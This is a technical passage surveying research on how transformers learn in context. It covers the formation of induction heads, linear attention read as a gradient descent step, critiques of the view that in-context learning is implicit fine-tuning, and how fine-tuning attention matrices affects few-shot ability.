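To find the cause of the sudden drop in loss, Singh and colleagues set some activations to their ideal values throughout training, so the model had to learn only the remaining parts. If the drop occurs because learning each part depends on the others, supplying all but one should make the loss fall smoothly. They used one second-layer head, which was enough to produce the drop.

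| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention | Everything else | Much the same |
| Whole first layer | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
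| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth decline |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three subcircuits interact: one attends and copies in the first layer, one matches in the second layer, and one copies the label to the output. These correspond roughly to α, β and γ.

A toy model shows why the interaction produces a plateau. Suppose the loss is (1 − abc)²/2, so training has to bring the product abc to 1. Gradient descent increases a at the rate bc(1 − abc). If all three numbers are 0.1, this rate is about 0.01, so a grows slowly. If a is 0.1 but b and c are already 1, the rate is 0.9, and a approaches 1 smoothly. Singh and colleagues used a version with vectors in place of numbers.

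Tracking the parts during ordinary training reveals this structure less clearly. Singh and colleagues took snapshots of an ordinary run and supplied an ideal attention pattern to each one, leaving copying as the only remaining part. The loss still dropped suddenly from one snapshot to the next. Copying had learned smoothly when the other parts were in place from the start, but in the ordinary run it improved suddenly because it was training alongside them.

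Supplying the first layer's output complicated the experiment because it also separated that output from the original embeddings, which made the second layer's task easier. Fixing the first layer's weights at values from a trained model caused a different problem. Learning was much slower when that model had a different random start, because the two models stored the same information in different directions.

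*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) offers separate evidence that the sudden change doesn't need a sudden change in the data. The training examples that contributed most to induction heads were spread evenly over training. Influential examples from earlier or later in training also worked when the researchers moved them into the 100 steps in which the heads usually emerge. The heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the examples in those steps.

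The three subcircuits also help explain how the data affect when the drop happens. More classes of character delayed it by slowing only the learning of matching, and more labels delayed it by slowing only the learning of copying. Muşat and colleagues' model can't show the effect of more labels because it reduces copying to the single number γ. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, but they didn't test this.

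### Why several induction heads form

All eight second-layer heads in Singh and colleagues' full model showed some induction behaviour. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, to about 98%, while removing any other had almost no effect. With only the strongest head left, the model also scored 98%, so the seven weaker heads together could replace it.

The model can learn the task with only one of its eight second-layer heads. When Singh and colleagues kept just one active during training, the model reached near-perfect accuracy whichever head they chose, but more slowly than with all eight. The extra heads therefore seem to form because they reduce the loss sooner, and they remain afterwards.

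The head that learned fastest by itself was also the first to emerge in the full model. But the second to emerge was the third slowest by itself, so one induction head probably affects which heads develop next.

The first layer had three previous-token heads, which did not pair one-to-one with the induction heads. One previous-token head supplied three induction heads, and one induction head could use any of the three previous-token heads. The other five first-layer heads helped with copying through value composition. Removing those five while keeping the second layer's attention patterns fixed reduced accuracy to 34%. Value composition played a larger role here than Elhage and colleagues found in their two-layer language model.

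In deeper models, the random initialization can also determine which layers the circuit uses. *Invariant Learning Dynamics* considers a model with three layers of one head each, where an induction head can use layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. The pair that formed the induction head changed sharply as two initial values varied. The circuit with the largest initial parameters did not always form, because large initial parameters in one circuit could suppress a second and so help the third.

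### Memorised answers reduce the gradient

Natural text allows a model to predict many tokens from memory, and this slows the formation of induction heads. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* gives the size of the effect for a two-layer model. Let f_r be the share of queries about rare tokens, which the model can't memorise, and f_v the share of queries about common tokens whose answer in the prompt differs from the usual one. Once the model has memorised the usual answers, the gradient for the induction head shrinks by a factor of

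f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

If 10% of queries are about rare tokens and 20% of the others have an unusual answer, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The induction head has nothing left to improve on the other 72% of queries. Memorising comes first because it needs only one direction in parameter space, while induction needs three.

Repetition has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears b times in a prompt made up mostly of other pairs, the gradient for the induction head is about b times as large. These two results give a mechanism for Chan and colleagues' finding that rare classes and clustered repeats favour in-context learning. Both results assume fixed value maps, and the first also assumes a large vocabulary.

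### Two thresholds of data diversity

Gibson and colleagues studied the same competition in transformers with MLPs, trained on sequences from K different ten-state Markov chains. The models moved between four phases, which differ in what the models use from the sequence and whether they rely on stored chains.

| | Uses how often each state appears | Uses which state follows which |
|---|---|---|
| Works on new chains | Predicts the most frequent states | Uses an induction head |
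| Recalls training chains | Identifies the chain from its state frequencies | Identifies the chain from its transitions |

Every model began by predicting from state frequencies. With fewer than about 94 chains, the model then learned to identify the chain, at first from state frequencies and gradually from transitions. It did this with the memorising circuit described earlier, which uses an average over the sequence. Above that number of chains, the model abruptly formed an induction head instead.

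The threshold at 94 chains arises because memorising takes longer with more chains, while an induction head takes about the same number of steps to form regardless of the number of chains. Whichever circuit predicts better at first gains influence over the output, and the other then receives less gradient. At 94 chains, runs that differed only in their random initialisation either formed an induction head fairly early or never formed one.

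Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how quickly the model learned each circuit. When they reduced the gradient for previous-token attention, the threshold roughly doubled. When they told the last MLP which chain had produced the sequence, the model memorised faster and the threshold rose tenfold. The first test is especially convincing because it changed only the speed of learning, not what the model computed or could represent.

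With between 94 and about 7,000 training chains, the model first formed an induction head but later switched to memorising the chains, because memorising can achieve a lower training loss. A ten-state chain has 90 independent transition probabilities, and a sequence of 256 states gives only about 26 observations of what follows each state. Identifying one of 1,000 known chains takes only about 10 bits, so a model that has memorised them can predict well after seeing less of the sequence. As training continued, the loss on the training chains kept falling while performance on new chains got worse, so the fading of in-context generalisation is a form of overfitting here.

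Above the second threshold, the model seems unable to store enough chains for memorising to help. The 7,000 figure is extrapolated from how long the induction head lasted at smaller K. A separate extrapolation from the share of chains memorised gave about 5,000. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, the limit depended mainly on the size of the averaged vector and the depth of the last MLP. Removing one hidden layer from that MLP lowered the limit by a factor of ten.

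The same circuit can also generalise. With enough different chains and an averaged vector of at least about 100 numbers, one for each possible transition, the stripped-down version predicted new chains nearly as well as the best method that counts transitions, even though it had no induction head. Whether a transformer memorises therefore depends on its capacity and data as well as on the kind of circuit it forms. The thresholds are hard to apply to language models because natural text doesn't come from a countable set of chains.

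### Formation time and context length

Gibson and colleagues also derived how long an induction head takes to form when the number of chains is very large. In their simplified circuit, δ (attention to the previous state) and β (matching) play the parts of Muşat and colleagues' α and β. Near the start,

dβ/dt ≈ c log N / N,  dδ/dt ≈ 0.03 / N

where N is the length of the sequence and c is a positive constant that depends on the chains.

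The signal for β again comes from faint traces in an untrained first layer. If B often follows A, the states up to and including B contain slightly more copies of A than usual. A uniform average over these states is enough to start the matching.

The signal for δ comes instead from a random chain being slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it has just left. Attending to the previous state therefore helps a little with the next prediction, even without a second layer. When Gibson and colleagues removed this effect by resampling the second-to-last state, δ grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. This agrees with Muşat and colleagues' equations, which lack this shortcut and have α growing as β²/2. In both models, matching in the second layer grows faster than previous-token attention in the first.

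The two theories differ much more on context length, N. Gibson and colleagues predict a formation time proportional to N / log N, while Muşat and colleagues predict N². Much of the difference comes from the number of matches. Muşat and colleagues' prompts contain one correct label however long they are, whereas in Gibson and colleagues' setup, the current state of a ten-state chain has appeared about N/10 times before. Each match adds to the gradient, so the additional matches cancel one factor of N. The logarithm comes from early positions, where each state has more weight because the average covers only a few states. The models also use different losses and outputs, so comparing the two laws doesn't isolate the effect of repetition.

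Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, measured the same relationship on natural text. They varied the batch size B and the context length C and fitted

number of updates = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

With a batch size of 16 and a context of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates. For models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the predicted and observed times, expressed in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. Model size made no significant difference.

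The table shows how each result changes the number of updates when the context grows from 100 to 1,000 pairs, states or tokens.

| Setting | Formation time | Change in updates |
|---|---|---|
| Muşat and colleagues, one matching pair | N² | × 100 |
| Gibson and colleagues, loss on the last prediction | N / log N | × 6.7 |
| Gibson and colleagues, loss on every prediction | N / (log N)² | × 4.4 |
| Aoyama and colleagues, natural text | C^−0.62 | × 0.24 |

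On natural text, longer contexts made induction heads form after fewer updates, the opposite of what both theories predict. One reason is that each update contains more tokens when the context is longer. Formation took 2.4 times as many tokens in the longer context. Longer passages also contain more repeated word pairs, but when Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of passages with such repeats, the strength of the heads changed, with no clear effect on when they appeared. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer.

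The optimizer may explain part of the disagreement. Both laws assume plain gradient descent, where a gradient ten times smaller means learning ten times slower. AdamW, a variant of Adam, rescales its steps, which can cancel this effect. When Gibson and colleagues used AdamW and computed the loss on every prediction, the formation time hardly depended on N. Their scaling law also failed with rotary position encoding, which many current language models use. The laws explain where the first signals for an induction head come from, but they can't yet predict when one will form in a language model.

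## Linear attention as gradient descent on the examples in context

Some prompts have answers that the model must calculate because it can't copy them. In a task called in-context linear regression, each example pairs a list of d numbers, x_i, with an answer y_i = w · x_i. The weights w change from prompt to prompt, so the model must use the n examples in the prompt to predict the answer for a new input x_q. The usual way to fit such weights is gradient descent. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one attention layer can carry out a gradient descent step in an ordinary forward pass.

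Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so a head multiplies each value by its raw score. The scores can be negative and don't have to add up to one. Without the softmax, the layer is simple enough for researchers to calculate what training should produce.

### One layer as one gradient step

The squared error of weights w on the prompt's examples is

(1/2n) Σ_i (w · x_i − y_i)²

This loss depends on the prompt and is separate from the training loss, whose gradient shapes the attention parameters. At w = 0, its gradient is −(1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i. One step from there with learning rate η gives the weights (η/n) Σ_i y_i x_i, which predict

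(η/n) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x_q)

for the query. A linear attention head outputs exactly this if its keys are the x_i, its values are the y_i and its query is x_q. In the construction, each example's input and answer share one token, and the query's token has 0 in place of an answer. W_Q and W_K keep only the input, W_V keeps only the answer, and W_O multiplies by η/n. The head never computes the new weights. It adds up the answers, each multiplied by how well its input matches the query.

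For example, suppose the input (1, 0) has the answer 2 and (0, 1) has the answer −1. The weights (2, −1) fit both, so the correct answer for the query (1, 1) is 1. With η = 1, the head outputs ½ (2 × 1 − 1 × 1) = 0.5, which is half the correct answer.

A second layer can take another gradient descent step because the first layer also updates the answer stored at each example, leaving only the part that the new weights don't explain. Here the remainders are 1 and −0.5, so the second layer adds ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, for a total of 0.75.

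Preconditioning can reach the answer in one step. It multiplies the gradient by a matrix, ideally the inverse of the inputs' covariance (1/n) Σ_i x_i x_iᵀ, treating their mean as zero. In the example, the covariance is ½ in each direction, so its inverse doubles the step and gives exactly 1. A learning rate of 2 would do the same, but only because both inputs have the same length. If the first example were (2, 0) with the answer 4, a plain step would give weights proportional to (4, −0.5), and no learning rate could turn those into (2, −1). The inverse covariance halves the first number and doubles the second, giving (2, −1).

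### The trained optimum

A head can precondition by scoring each example as x_iᵀ A x_q, where A is part of its QK circuit. But A is fixed after training, so it has to work well on average across prompts and can't be the inverse covariance of every one.

In *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023) worked out the best choice. They drew inputs from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C, and weights w from a standard normal distribution. Each token has d + 1 numbers, so the merged matrices have d + 1 rows and columns. For a layer that averages over the n examples, and leaving aside a sign convention, the training loss has a global minimum at

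W_QK = [A 0; 0 0],  W_OV = [0 0; 0 1],  A = (C + (C + tr(C) I) / n)⁻¹

where tr(C) is the sum of the inputs' variances and I is the identity matrix. The upper-left d × d block of the query-key matrix therefore holds the inverse covariance, in a regularised form. The output-value matrix has one non-zero entry, which copies the answer.

The extra terms in A come from the variation between prompts. The layer predicts wᵀ Ĉ A x_q, where Ĉ is the covariance of one prompt's examples, and the average squared error is smallest when A is the inverse of the average of Ĉ², times C. If Ĉ always equalled C, A would be C⁻¹. With few examples, Ĉ varies widely, which makes the average of Ĉ² larger and A smaller.

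If a layer trains on two-example prompts whose inputs have two independent components, each with variance ½, then A is 0.8 times the identity. In the example above, this trained layer outputs 0.4, which is further from 1 than the plain step's output. That example is unusually favourable to full preconditioning because its covariance happens to equal C. With 100 examples per training prompt, A would be about 1.94 times the identity, close to the inverse covariance, which is 2 times the identity.

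A layer trained on long prompts can do badly on short ones. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026), which mainly studies how fine-tuning changes this model, uses a layer trained on 1,000 examples per prompt as its test case. With equal variance in every direction and no noise in the answers, the theory predicts that the layer does worse with 1 to d − 2 examples than with none. With no examples it answers zero, which is a better guess than a badly preconditioned gradient step gives.

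Experiments support the single-layer theory. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on prompts with ten examples of ten numbers each, with new regression weights in every prompt. After they corrected for scale, the trained matrices matched their construction. The correction is harmless because doubling W_QK and halving W_OV leaves the output unchanged. Averaging the trained and constructed matrices gave a layer with the same loss as either. On inputs larger than those in training, the layer's error and gradient descent's error rose together. The match between parameters is much stronger evidence than similar predictions alone would be.

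Ahn and colleagues' theorem describes the best parameters but doesn't show that training finds them. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) credits a separate paper with proving that training one such head converges to the global minimum.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained models with two and five layers beat plain gradient descent run for the same number of steps. The models closely matched a variant of gradient descent in which each layer also transforms the inputs, shrinking them most in the directions where they vary most, so that later steps make more even progress. For models with many layers, Ahn and colleagues prove only that some preconditioned algorithms are critical points of the training loss, where its gradient is zero, so these algorithms may not be the best solutions.

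The construction also assumes that each input shares a token with its answer, which is rare in text. When von Oswald and colleagues put inputs and answers in separate tokens, a two-layer model learned to combine neighbouring tokens in its first layer and then matched one gradient step, not two. Training took about ten times as long and worked only with a softmax in the first layer. The first layer does much the same job as the previous-token head in an induction circuit.

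### Merged and separate query and key matrices

Theorists usually train W_QK as a single matrix, as *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) still does, although W_Q and W_K are trained separately in real transformers. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) showed that both versions reach the same solution but with different training dynamics.

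Let β = (1/n) Σ_i y_i x_i, the same sum as in the gradient step. A head with merged key and query matrices contributes v βᵀ U x_q, where the number v is its value weight and U is its d × d query-key block. A head with separate rank-one key and query matrices contributes v (β · k)(q · x_q), where k and q are vectors. With as many heads as input dimensions, the two versions can represent the same functions.

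When training starts from small parameters, the merged model's loss stays flat and then drops once. Its training has only two kinds of fixed point, one where all the parameters are zero and one at the global minimum. With separate rank-one matrices, there are 2^d fixed points at which the model computes different functions, one for each subset of the covariance's d eigenvectors (the principal directions in which the inputs vary). Training passes close to d + 1 of them, adding one direction at a time from the largest variance to the smallest, so the loss falls in up to d steps with plateaus between them.

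At the plateau after m drops in the loss, the model performs approximate principal component regression, which uses only the m directions with the largest variance. In one experiment the variances were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For very long prompts, the theory predicts plateaus at losses of 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The experiment used 31 examples per prompt, for which the formula gives about 1, 0.64, 0.38, 0.21 and 0.14, and the measured plateaus matched these values. The time to learn a direction scales as the inverse square of its variance, so the last direction takes about 16 times as long as the first.

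The plateaus arise because each parameter's gradient is scaled by the other parameters, so it is very small when they all start near zero, as in the toy model with the product abc. A merged head multiplies two trained quantities, v and U, which at first grow exponentially. A head with separate matrices multiplies three, and near zero its value weight v grows at a rate proportional to λ²v², where λ is the variance of the direction it is learning. Making the initial parameters ten times smaller therefore lengthens the merged model's plateau by a fixed amount, but makes the first plateau with separate matrices about ten times longer.

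The number of plateaus also depends on the rank of each head. In a model with eight input dimensions, heads of rank one produced eight plateaus, while heads of rank four produced only two clear ones. Once a head's value weight has grown, it strengthens the gradient for every key and query pair in that head, so the head learns its remaining directions quickly. By the same reasoning, a full-rank head would have only the first clear plateau even with separate W_Q and W_K, so the staircase comes from low rank as well as from separating the two matrices.

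When Zhang and colleagues restored the softmax, the loss again dropped once with merged matrices and several times with separate ones. Larger initial parameters shortened the plateaus, and at the largest setting the loss declined smoothly.

The amount of data can affect both the solution training reaches and the path it takes. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) compared the two versions on a fixed set of training prompts. When there were fewer prompts than the square of the input dimension, the trained version with separate matrices had lower error on new prompts. With plenty of data, both versions reached a similar solution.

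### Do language models do the same?

Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesised that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, but expected their results to explain only part of a complex process. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) went further in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, describing in-context learning in GPT models as implicit fine-tuning.

Their argument removes the softmax and splits a head's output into a part from the query's own text and a part from the examples. Writing x′_i for the residual stream at the examples' tokens, the second part is

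Σ_i (W_V x′_i)(W_K x′_i)ᵀ q

The sum of outer products acts on the query vector q like a change to a weight matrix. A gradient step also changes a matrix by a sum of outer products, so Dai and colleagues call the vectors W_V x′_i "meta-gradients". But in a gradient step, one vector in each product is an error signal calculated from a loss. The algebra doesn't show that a language model's values are error signals, because they could equally be copies of tokens, as in an induction head.

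Dai and colleagues also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, using GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on six classification tasks. Putting examples in the prompt corrected more than 85% of the mistakes that fine-tuning corrected. This overlap is weak evidence that in-context learning works like fine-tuning, since two unrelated methods that are both accurate will correct many of the same mistakes. For example, on one sentiment task, the smaller model with examples in the prompt correctly classified 92.7% of all sentences and 91.8% of the sentences that fine-tuning had corrected.

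Dai and colleagues also measured whether the two methods changed attention outputs in the same direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.19 for the smaller model and 0.23 for the larger, compared with almost zero for random changes. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) found a problem with this comparison. Dai and colleagues rescaled each output to length one before subtracting the original output, so part of the original remained in both differences. Two unrelated random changes can then have a similarity of 0.25 if they are large enough.

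The other problem is more damaging. Deutch and colleagues repeated the test without the rescaling and added a model with random, untrained parameters, which can't learn from examples. For five of the tasks, the table gives the cosine similarity between changes due to examples in the prompt and changes due to fine-tuning.

| What changes | Model | SST2 | SST5 | MR | Subj | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
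| Attention outputs | Trained | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Attention outputs | Untrained | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Attention scores | Trained | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention scores | Untrained | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

The untrained model did about as well as the trained one on attention outputs, so a similarity of this size can't be evidence of a learned algorithm. Training did make a clear difference to attention scores on some tasks.

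Deutch and colleagues also point out that in fine-tuning, the gradient for a layer depends on the layers after it, whereas a prompt can affect a layer only through the layers before it. They tried a version of gradient descent that updates each layer using only that layer's own prediction. On six tasks, this raised the average similarity of attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

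Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some transformer parameters perform gradient descent on a given task from the claim that ordinary language-model training produces such parameters. The regression results establish only the first claim, because the regression models are trained directly on prompts full of regression examples, while language models are trained on general text.

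Shen and colleagues object that the constructed W_Q and W_K would be more than 99.99% zeros at the size of LLaMA-7B, while the model's real matrices are much less sparse. But a model could store inputs and answers along rotated directions of the residual stream and run the same algorithm with no zeros. Their objection about the order of the examples is stronger. Gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order, but the predictions of language models depend on it. Gradient descent on one example at a time is also sensitive to order, but in-context learning in LLaMA-7B was considerably more sensitive.

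Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the same examples they had put in its prompt. They compared the ten most likely next tokens after fine-tuning with the ten most likely under in-context learning. These two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On a news classification task, it reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512. The 69% was comparable to the accuracy of in-context learning with only a few examples.

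These results are strong evidence against the idea that a prompt acts like fine-tuning the whole model, but weaker evidence against the idea that the network runs gradient descent on a small model inside it, which the regression construction describes. Shen and colleagues tested the second idea only by fine-tuning W_V in one middle or one late layer, and say that searching every subset of parameters was computationally infeasible.

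Studies of particular heads have so far given little support to the hidden-model version. Gao and Gao found no gradient step in label retrieval. In the capital-naming task, a gradient step from zero on France and Japan could not produce "Cairo".

### The prompt as a change to MLP weights

There is also an exact sense in which a prompt changes a model's weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first matrix is W. Let a be the attention layer's output for the query alone, and a + δ its output when the context is present. In the simplest case, without skip connections, the MLP receives W(a + δ). The same result comes from removing the context and changing W by

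ΔW = W δ aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because ΔW a = W δ. This matrix has rank one, and it is the smallest change, by Frobenius norm, that gives the MLP's first layer the same result. It requires only that a is not zero.

Suppose W is the identity, a = (1, 0) and the context adds δ = (0, 2). Then ΔW is zero except for a 2 in the lower left, and the changed matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), the same output W gives with the context present. Unlike Dai and colleagues' argument, this works with the softmax in place. With skip connections, the formula also needs a change to a bias vector. In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, Dherin and colleagues found that the outputs with the context and with the changed weights agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to a more general transformer block, again with a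 rank-one change, and leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

The formula compares two forward passes, one with the context and one without, and gives the change to W, ΔW, that would account for the difference. The model never computes ΔW. The formula holds for any prompt and any parameters, including random ones before training, and even if a recurrent network replaces attention. It therefore can't explain why a trained network learns from examples.

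Adding the context one token at a time gives a sequence of weight changes, which Dherin and colleagues write as steps of gradient descent. They acknowledge that any sequence of changes G_1, G_2, … can be written this way, since one can choose for each step a linear loss whose gradient is −G_i divided by the learning rate. For instance, when an induction head copies "Dursley", its effect on the next MLP is also a rank-one weight change and can be written as a gradient descent step, even though the head is only copying.

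Evidence that a transformer runs a learning algorithm has to show that the weight changes follow from a loss related to the task. In the regression construction, an example that the current weights already predict correctly contributes nothing to the next step, because its remainder is zero. The weight-change formula does not require this. Dherin and colleagues do offer some evidence linking the changes to a loss. For linear attention with suitably chosen parameters, their weight change reduces to one step of gradient descent on the squared error. In a transformer trained on regression, the implied changes also pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples, and reduced the error similarly. They report no such comparison for a language model.

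The exact change also depends on the query. In the small example above, the change would have no effect on a query with a = (0, 1), even if the context should alter its answer too. Fine-tuning instead produces one set of weights that is used for all queries. Dherin and colleagues looked for a single weight change that would approximate the context's effect on many queries. In a one-layer regression model, this change became more accurate on new queries as they fitted it to more queries, up to 100, but it remained an approximation.

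## What fine-tuning attention parameters does to in-context learning

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model, training it further on one task so that it can answer without examples in the prompt (zero-shot). This keeps prompts short but can make the model worse at using examples when a prompt contains them. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) found that fine-tuning on a single task weakened in-context learning on others. One cause was that the model overfitted to the task's format at the very beginning of fine-tuning. The paper's remedy is to first train a removable "soft prompt", a set of vectors that captures the format, and then fine-tune the model with the soft prompt attached.

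In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared how much fine-tuning lowered scores with and without examples in the prompt. They fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on three sequences of tasks, then tested them on four other tasks. In all twelve runs, the average score fell more with five examples than without any, and in two runs the score without examples rose. In the worst case, Llama-2-7B-chat lost 4.5 points without examples and 19.6 with five.

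### Where a linear model stores a task

Lee and colleagues worked out how this can happen in one linear attention layer that has learned regression in context. Each example is a token (1, x_i, y_i), and the query is (1, x_q, 0). The layer predicts

(1/(n + 1)) Σ_i (u · x_i + b y_i)(q + x_iᵀ A x_q)

where i runs over the n examples and the query itself. The vector u and the number b belong to the value matrix. The number q and the d × d block A belong to the merged query-key matrix.

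Suppose the inputs have variance 1 in every direction. Pretraining on long prompts then gives u = 0, b = 1, q = 0 and A = I, so the layer computes the preconditioned gradient step described earlier. If the prompt has no examples, the layer predicts zero for every query.

Fine-tuning should make it predict w_0 · x_q without examples, where w_0 is the target task. The only token is then the query, so the prediction is

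(u · x_q)(q + x_qᵀ A x_q)

This equals w_0 · x_q for every query only if the term x_qᵀ A x_q is zero. If training can change all the parameters, the best solution is u = c w_0, q = 1/c and A = 0, for any positive c. This solution stores the task in the value matrix and zeroes the block that compared the query with the examples.

The fully tuned layer gives every token the same score, regardless of the token's content. With n examples in the prompt, the layer averages their inputs and answers without regard to the query, and divides its stored answer by n + 1. If c = 1, a single example raises the squared error on the target task from 0.1 to about 1.4 in the setting below. As the number of examples grows without limit, the averages and the prediction both go to zero.

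If training can change only the value matrix, A stays at I and q at 0. The zero-shot prediction is then (u · x_q)‖x_q‖². No u makes this exactly right for every query, because ‖x_q‖² varies, but u = w_0/(d + 4) comes closest. Without examples, b has no effect, so zero-shot training gives no reason to change it. Given unlimited examples of some task w, the layer predicts (w + w_0/(d + 4)) · x_q, which is the right answer plus a small contribution from the target task.

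The table gives the squared errors on the target task for d = 5, a noise variance of 0.1 and a w_0 of length 1. The lowest possible error is 0.1 because of the noise, and always predicting zero gives an error of 1.1.

| Parameters tuned | No examples | Unlimited examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Value matrix only | 0.322 | 0.112 |

With value-only tuning, the zero-shot error is 0.1 + 2/9 ≈ 0.322 and the long-prompt error is 0.1 + 1/81 ≈ 0.112. (A figure caption in the paper gives 3.1 for the zero-shot error, which doesn't match the paper's formula.) Value-only tuning therefore loses some zero-shot accuracy but keeps nearly all of the layer's ability to learn from a long prompt.

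### Adding a few-shot loss

Zero-shot training leaves b undetermined, so a developer could tune b to improve few-shot performance by adding a loss on prompts with examples of the target task. With many such examples, the best b is 8/9, because the value matrix already supplies 1/9 of the target's answer and the examples need to supply only the rest. The error then falls from 0.112 to 0.1.

This adjustment is wrong for any other task. On the opposite task, −w_0, the stored part points in the wrong direction, so the layer predicts 7/9 of the correct answer and the error rises from 0.112 to 0.149. For tasks of equal strength, the extra error from using the target's best b on another task, instead of that task's own best b, is proportional to (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the cosine similarity between the two tasks. An unrelated task, with ρ = 0, has a quarter of the extra error of the opposite task.

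Lee and colleagues trained such layers with 20 examples per prompt in both pretraining and the few-shot loss. The errors on the target task matched the theory. Their formulas give the following errors for 20 examples, with c = 0.52 for the fully tuned layer.

| Training | Target task | Opposite task |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| All parameters, zero-shot loss | 1.41 | 1.25 |
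| Value matrix, zero-shot loss | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Value matrix, with few-shot loss | 0.32 | 0.46 |

Value-only tuning still worsens performance on the opposite task here, but far less than tuning all the parameters. In the experiments, value-only tuning had the lowest few-shot error on the opposite task of all the fine-tuning methods. Layers with two heads, or with separate query and key matrices, showed similar trends.

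Lee and colleagues also prove that near the fully tuned solution, a training step on the few-shot loss increases the zero-shot error. In their experiments, they therefore reduced the weight of the few-shot loss to zero as training went on.

### The test on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct

Lee and colleagues tested whether the same pattern appears in a language model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a matrix and trains a low-rank matrix to add to it. For each choice of matrices to fine-tune, they kept the learning rate that gave the best zero-shot humanities accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent.

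| Matrices tuned | Humanities, 0 examples | Humanities, 7 examples | STEM, 0 examples | STEM, 7 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 70.1 | 70.7 | 71.8 |
| W_Q, W_K and W_V | 69.3 | 66.1 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| W_Q | 66.1 | 68.6 | 67.4 | 71.2 |
| W_K | 66.4 | 69.1 | 70.8 | 74.1 |
| W_V | 70.2 | 67.8 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| W_V, with few-shot loss | 69.6 | 68.4 | 52.3 | 65.3 |

Some of this fits the theory. After tuning all three matrices, examples lowered accuracy on humanities questions instead of raising it. Tuning W_V alone raised zero-shot accuracy slightly more and lowered few-shot accuracy less. Adding the few-shot loss slightly raised few-shot accuracy on humanities and lowered accuracy on STEM, although the largest drop was in zero-shot STEM accuracy, which the theory doesn't address.

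Damage to the QK circuit explains the results for W_Q and W_K less well. If it were the main problem, tuning either matrix should hurt few-shot accuracy more than tuning W_V, but on humanities it hurt less. This may be because these models also learned less. Even so, for each point of zero-shot accuracy gained on humanities, few-shot accuracy fell by nearly the same amount with W_K tuned (about 0.38 points) as with W_V tuned (about 0.36). It fell by 0.64 points with W_Q tuned and 0.72 with all three matrices tuned.

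These differences are also small for the size of the test. The four MMLU categories had 1,000 questions in total. If the categories were about equal in size, the 1.7-point advantage on humanities from fine-tuning W_V rather than all three matrices is about four questions. The paper's standard errors come from repeating the evaluation three times, so they don't include the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

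Since Qwen may already have seen similar questions in training, Lee and colleagues also tested it on an artificial task, counting the words in an MMLU question. With seven examples, the value-only model scored 47.8% and the fully tuned one 46.6%. They call this evidence supportive rather than conclusive, and say the same about how the theory applies to large models in general.

The theorem shows one way that zero-shot training can destroy in-context learning, but it doesn't establish how much of the loss in a deep softmax model happens that way. In the linear model, a zero-shot prompt is a single token, so there is nothing to look up and A only interferes with the prediction. A language model has to attend to the words of a question even when the prompt has no examples, so zero-shot training still favors keeping much of its QK circuits. The language model can also store a new task in its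 MLPs, which the linear layer lacks. Finally, the theorem describes the end point of training, while ordinary fine-tuning often stops after a few passes over a small dataset.

### Tuning one matrix at a time

Other researchers had already compared the attention matrices, but only by how well the model learned the new task. *LoRA* (2021) fixed the number of trainable parameters in GPT-3 at 18 million. On WikiSQL, a test of writing database queries, tuning W_Q and W_V gave 73.7% accuracy, the same as tuning all four matrices at a lower rank, while tuning W_Q and W_K gave 71.4%.

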